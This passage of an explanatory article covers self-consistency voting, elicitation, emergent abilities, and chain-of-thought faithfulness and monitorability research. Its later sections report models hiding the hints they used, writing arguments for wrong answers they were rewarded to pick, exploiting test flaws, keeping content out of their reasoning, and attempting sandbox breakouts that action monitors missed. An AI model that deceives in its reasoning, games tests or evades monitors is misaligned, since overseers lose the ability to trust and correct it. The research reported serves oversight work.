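UL2 gained little because it rarely reached a correct answer, and voting can only choose among the answers sampled. The 78.0% came from a model that the paper lists at 175B parameters. This was close to 80%, a score that Cobbe and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to reach only with a vastly larger model. On the 2017 algebra dataset, voting raised PaLM's score from 35.8% to 48.3%, well above that of the small trained network that had narrowly beaten PaLM without voting. Gains on commonsense questions were mostly smaller, such as 1.7 points for PaLM on CSQA.

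Voting also helped on some tasks where chain-of-thought prompting alone lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, an inference dataset, PaLM scored 85.8% with standard prompting, 81.0% with chain of thought, and 88.4% with chain of thought and a vote. Standard prompting had only one attempt per question, but more attempts would hardly have helped it. Voting needs reasoning that can vary before the answer, and when the output is just one word, the most frequent sample is the word that greedy decoding already picks.

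### Alternatives to a plain count

The team tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, averaged per token so that long solutions were not penalised. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights and 74.4% with equal votes. The weights were nearly equal because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Without the adjustment for length, the score fell to 59.9%.

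Later attempts to weight the votes have had mixed results. In 2025, Taubenfeld and colleagues reported that weighting each vote by the model's confidence in it beat a plain count in nearly all their tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven confidence-weighted methods on eight open models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote.

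The 2022 team also compared sampling with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and tends to produce near-copies. On the algebra dataset, with ten paths per question, UL2 scored 16.1% with its best beam, 21.2% with a vote over the beams, and 25.3% with a vote over samples. This is weak evidence, since guessing among five options would score 20%. In a more convincing test on LaMDA, the team shuffled the exemplars into 40 orders, decoded greedily with each, and took a vote. This scored 19.2% on GSM8K, compared with 17.1% from a single prompt and 27.7% from sampling. Reordering the exemplars did not produce enough useful variety in the reasoning.

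Letting different models vote didn't help either. A vote between PaLM and the much weaker LaMDA scored 36.9%, almost 20 points less than PaLM alone.

### What it costs, and where it applies

Generating 40 outputs takes about 40 times as much computation as generating one. The paper suggests starting with five or ten, since the gains level off quickly. Developers can also stop sampling once the answers settle. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) cites a 2023 method by Aggarwal and colleagues that cut the number of samples by up to 7.9 times and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

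Self-consistency has less room to improve strong models. Loo found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at about 15 times the cost. This removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, but those were only a handful of questions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, and its accuracy on MATH-500 declined slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the decline may not apply to a plain vote.

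Counting votes also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Two good essays will almost never be identical. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as strictly limited to tasks whose answers can match exactly. The 2022 paper suggested that voting could extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

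On GSM8K, LaMDA's winning answer was more likely to be correct when more of its samples agreed on it. The team therefore proposed using agreement to estimate a model's uncertainty, so that users could treat a split vote as a warning. This works when wrong samples give different answers, as they often do on word problems whose answer could be any number. A multiple-choice question with four options has only three wrong answers, and one may be designed to tempt, so many samples may agree on it.

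Bahuguna (2026) tested such a case in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics with wrong options designed to be plausible. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models not trained as reasoning models. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses, then registered the hypotheses before testing them on the other 151.

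A vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the 198 questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on some questions. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of samples but gives one wrong option more often, a single sample is right 30% of the time and a large vote almost never is. A model that is right only a third of the time will face many such questions, so the high share of questions harmed by voting is less alarming than it sounds.

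The results for agreement are more damaging. The table shows the percentage of winning answers that were correct, grouped by the share of samples that agreed with them.

| Share of samples in agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 33.9 | 30.4 |
| 50–75% | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| 75–100% | 52.5 | 28.6 |

Strong agreement among samples was somewhat informative about whether Qwen was right, though its answers were still wrong almost half the time. Agreement was no help for Llama, but Llama was barely better than guessing, and only 35 questions reached its highest level of agreement. Bahuguna also tried accepting the most common answer from eight samples when at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy.

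These numbers come from two small models on one benchmark, but larger models can show the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi notes that the samples came from students in a graduate course and that nobody logged the exact model versions, so the figure is somewhat rough. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89–95% of 1,037 questions from law school admission tests. When they were wrong, they usually repeated the same wrong answer, so voting added less than two points. Small models' answers varied far more, and voting added 3.9 to 4.9 points.

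Reasoning itself seems to make errors more uniform. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, of 8B and 32B parameters, whose written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the network. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32B model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, so there were fewer problems for a vote to get wrong. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

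Very small models have the opposite problem. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took votes over five samples from models of about 1B parameters or less on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, and in one of eight settings it scored three points lower than greedy decoding. In 80–90% of these reversals, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so low agreement was a useful warning here.

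### Voted scores and voted training labels

Researchers now often report the accuracy of a majority vote, written maj@64 when the vote is over 64 samples. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sample, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 is right. These scores can differ widely, so results are comparable only if they use the same measure and number of samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems and drew 16 samples for each. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could not have fixed most of the errors.

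Researchers also used voting to train models without answer keys. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 solutions from PaLM 540B for each training question, kept every solution that ended in the most frequent answer, and fine-tuned PaLM on them. Its GSM8K score with voting rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. With a single chain of thought, the tuned model did about as well as the original did with voting, so it needed much less sampling to reach similar accuracy.

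*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a continuous process called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each test question 64 times, and training rewards outputs that match the majority answer. The majority answers get better as the model improves. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. These scores are not comparable with ordinary ones because the model trains on the test questions, though without their answers.

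At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match even a wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when errors cluster, training rewards a popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote grows with each round.

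Training a model for too long on its own majority votes can ruin it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that rewards from majority votes at first worked about as well as rewards from true answers. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which made its votes unanimous. Stopping earlier prevents the collapse, but reliably choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

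## How the three results changed the testing and study of language models

By the end of 2022, the same model, with its weights unchanged, could score very differently on the same test. Changing only the prompt could raise text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from about 10% to 49%, so testing it with just the plain question would have badly underestimated it. A low score therefore sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because another way of asking might work better.

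A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability, and elicitation is the effort to raise that bound through prompting, tuning or extra computation. It matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer might conclude that a model cannot help with a harmful task, release it, and then learn that it can when given a better prompt.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C uses a technique, and C′ is the estimated computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without it, the gain is C′/C.

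On GSM8K, for example, the 62B PaLM model solved 29.9% of the problems with chain-of-thought prompting, while the 540B model solved 17.9% with standard prompting. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives their training compute as about 2.9 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Eight worked exemplars therefore improved the score more than an 8.6-fold increase in training compute did. Matching the smaller model's score with standard prompting would probably take an increase well above 8.6-fold, since the gap was 12 points, but measuring it would require a PaLM larger than 540B.

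Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, so most of their estimates are lower bounds of this kind. Some of these estimates follow.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; lower elsewhere | none | 5 to 50 |
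| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific data | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | 1 |
| The same, with majority voting | over 6 in science, over 2,000 in maths | about 10% | over 16 in science, over 64 in maths |
| InstructGPT's training | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many academic tests | about 0.31% | 1 |

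The 3,900 in the InstructGPT row reflects a gain in one skill that extra pretraining hardly improves at all. InstructGPT's training did not make GPT-3 as useful as a model with 3,900 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one benchmark is usually narrower than the gain from more training. They have little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall pattern, which is that most of the techniques they studied had estimates above 5.

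Davidson and colleagues also warn that many more people can improve a model than can build one, and that they can do so after its developer has finished testing. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%, which for GPT-4 would be under $5,000. They suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a level of ability below the one considered dangerous. This is sensible, but nobody can say how wide the buffer should be, because it has to cover techniques that don't exist yet.

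### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical graph of such an ability, performance stays close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540B parameters without the changes they had proposed, so increasing the scale was enough.

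The definition also covered techniques, which counted as emergent if they brought no benefit, or did harm, until the model was large enough. Wei, Tay and colleagues listed instruction tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency as emergent, all at 68B parameters in Google's LaMDA family.

Much of the later dispute is about how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step of an eight-step problem right, and earns a point only if all eight are right. If it gets 50% of steps right, it solves 0.4% of the problems. At 70% it solves 6%, at 90% it solves 43%, and at 95% it solves 66%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

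Wei, Tay and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was close to random. But they thought the choice of metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no steps to give partial credit for.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo generalized the objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that all-or-nothing metrics create most of the reported jumps. Classification tasks are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. The probability of the right option can rise for a long time before it exceeds that of the most likely wrong one.

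The objection applies to the three Google results to different degrees. It applies well to chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, where problems take up to eight steps and only the final answer counts. Small models scored lower with written steps than without. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time gets all eight right only 1.7% of the time, and may do better by guessing the answer. As the model's steps become more reliable, writing them out eventually becomes more accurate than guessing, without any sudden change in the model.

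Self-consistency adds its own threshold, since the result of a vote among many sampled answers changes from wrong to right once the correct answer becomes more common than any wrong one. The choice of metric matters much less for FLAN. Its instruction tuning made small models worse, but later projects avoided this with other training methods.

The 68B threshold did not hold for the other two methods either, since both helped smaller models outside the LaMDA family. Wei, Tay and colleagues had cautioned that better data or training could lower the size at which an ability appears. Their list of such abilities includes using a scratchpad for eight-digit addition, which began to help at 40M parameters.

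Even if another metric improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one in practice, because someone who asks for a working program needs all of it to work. Wei, Tay and colleagues found that the loss improved early, but they could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still has a section on whether emergent abilities exist, and describes them as hard to predict from smaller models.

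### What the written steps reveal

Chain-of-thought prompting also gave researchers a model's written reasoning steps to examine. Wei and colleagues described these steps as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that helped show how it might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. They added that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

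"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a review of 100 solutions that LaMDA 137B wrote to GSM8K problems, 50 with the right answer and 50 with a wrong one. Of the solutions with the right answer, 48 were sound and two had reached it by luck. Of those with a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct apart from a small mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings. The written steps were therefore useful for finding errors, but a sound solution may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

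Faithfulness is the extent to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested it in 2025 with a design adapted from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. When the model used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

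Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, such as an answer that came with a message about unauthorised access to the system, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

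Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote arguments for the wrong answer.

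These rates come from quizzes in which a model can copy an answer without writing any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this may make the results worse than they would be on harder tasks, where a model might have to write down what it is actually doing. LaMDA's GSM8K results also suggest this, since its gain from chain-of-thought prompting disappeared when the reasoning steps came after the answer.

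### The case for monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety proposal on this difference. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper recommends that developers use automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent, so that a person or program can block or review what the model does next.

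Korbak and colleagues argue mainly from the limited depth of a transformer, which forces any long enough sequence of dependent steps to pass through the text that the model writes. If serious harms such as sabotage require long planning, a monitor should be able to read some of that planning. Models often write out their steps even when a task doesn't require it, but Korbak and colleagues consider this habit much less reliable.

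Some researchers also think that the chain of thought of newer reasoning models is more revealing than the steps an ordinary chatbot writes when prompted. Developers train a chatbot's whole output to look helpful and harmless, but they usually reward a reasoning model only for its final result, which puts less pressure on its chain of thought to look good. Researchers have found such models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

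Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their argument. The text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, some dangerous acts may need little planning, and future models may not write in a form people can understand. They describe monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, as fragile. Rewarding a chain of thought for its appearance could make it less informative, and new architectures might do more of the reasoning without text. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when training and releasing models, for example by returning to an earlier version if monitorability declines.

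OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for monitorability, and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI developers run standard tests and, other things being equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

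A good result on such a test does not show that the reasoning is faithful, and a monitor may not understand reasoning that is. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem. In one study, three language models were given the correct answers and asked to judge another model's analyses of security flaws in code. When they judged a 14B DeepSeek model, their verdicts were right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 53%. Yet changing the DeepSeek model's internal signal for having identified a flaw altered its conclusion in 15 of 59 cases, more often than random changes did. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to its computation, even though the judges could not assess it.

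In the other study, a monitor correctly identified the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning helped. The samples were small, and checking technical claims about code is probably harder than spotting an openly stated plan to cheat. Still, a monitorability score needs to be compared with what a monitor could achieve without the chain of thought.

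### Ability without written steps

If monitoring a model's written reasoning works because hard tasks require that reasoning, it becomes less reliable as models do more without writing. Researchers now measure how much a model can do without written steps by making it answer immediately, much as Wei and colleagues did with standard prompting in 2022. A poor score on such a test was then a weakness to overcome, but it is reassuring for monitoring because it suggests that the model still needs to write out its reasoning.

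Models no longer score so poorly without written working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how long the problems would take a person.

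AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

OpenAI's researchers had reached a similar conclusion in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Some changes in architecture and better text prediction in pretraining improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers call the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models'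 chains of thought to become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better, reliably do more without written reasoning. This is awkward for monitoring because pretraining is meant to improve text prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, and is closely related to the measure that improved smoothly even where results in 2022 appeared to jump. If the relationship holds, developers could use perplexity to forecast when a model will be able to do a given task without written reasoning. draganover wants all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

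Architecture could speed up the change. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times for each token. Such a design allows a longer calculation before the model writes anything, which weakens the argument from limited depth. OpenAI's own tests also found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety document published with the model, as reporting that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

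Monitoring what a model does has also become harder for developers. In AISI's least protected simulated test environment, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the breakouts that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, 凤凰网 reports, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It missed 32% for a newer model that AISI did not identify. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so about one run in six ended in an undetected breakout. AISI tested a version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off to learn what the model could do, not what customers would normally see. The monitor caught nearly all the breakouts that required the most complex actions.

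Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y. The quantity they use is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In models they had not altered this way, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

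But a reader can sometimes predict a model's answer perfectly from a chain of thought that doesn't give the real reason for it. When Claude used a hint and then wrote a long argument for option C, a reader could have confidently predicted that it would answer C. Running Anthropic's hint test on models trained with this method would show whether they also give the real reasons for their answers more often.
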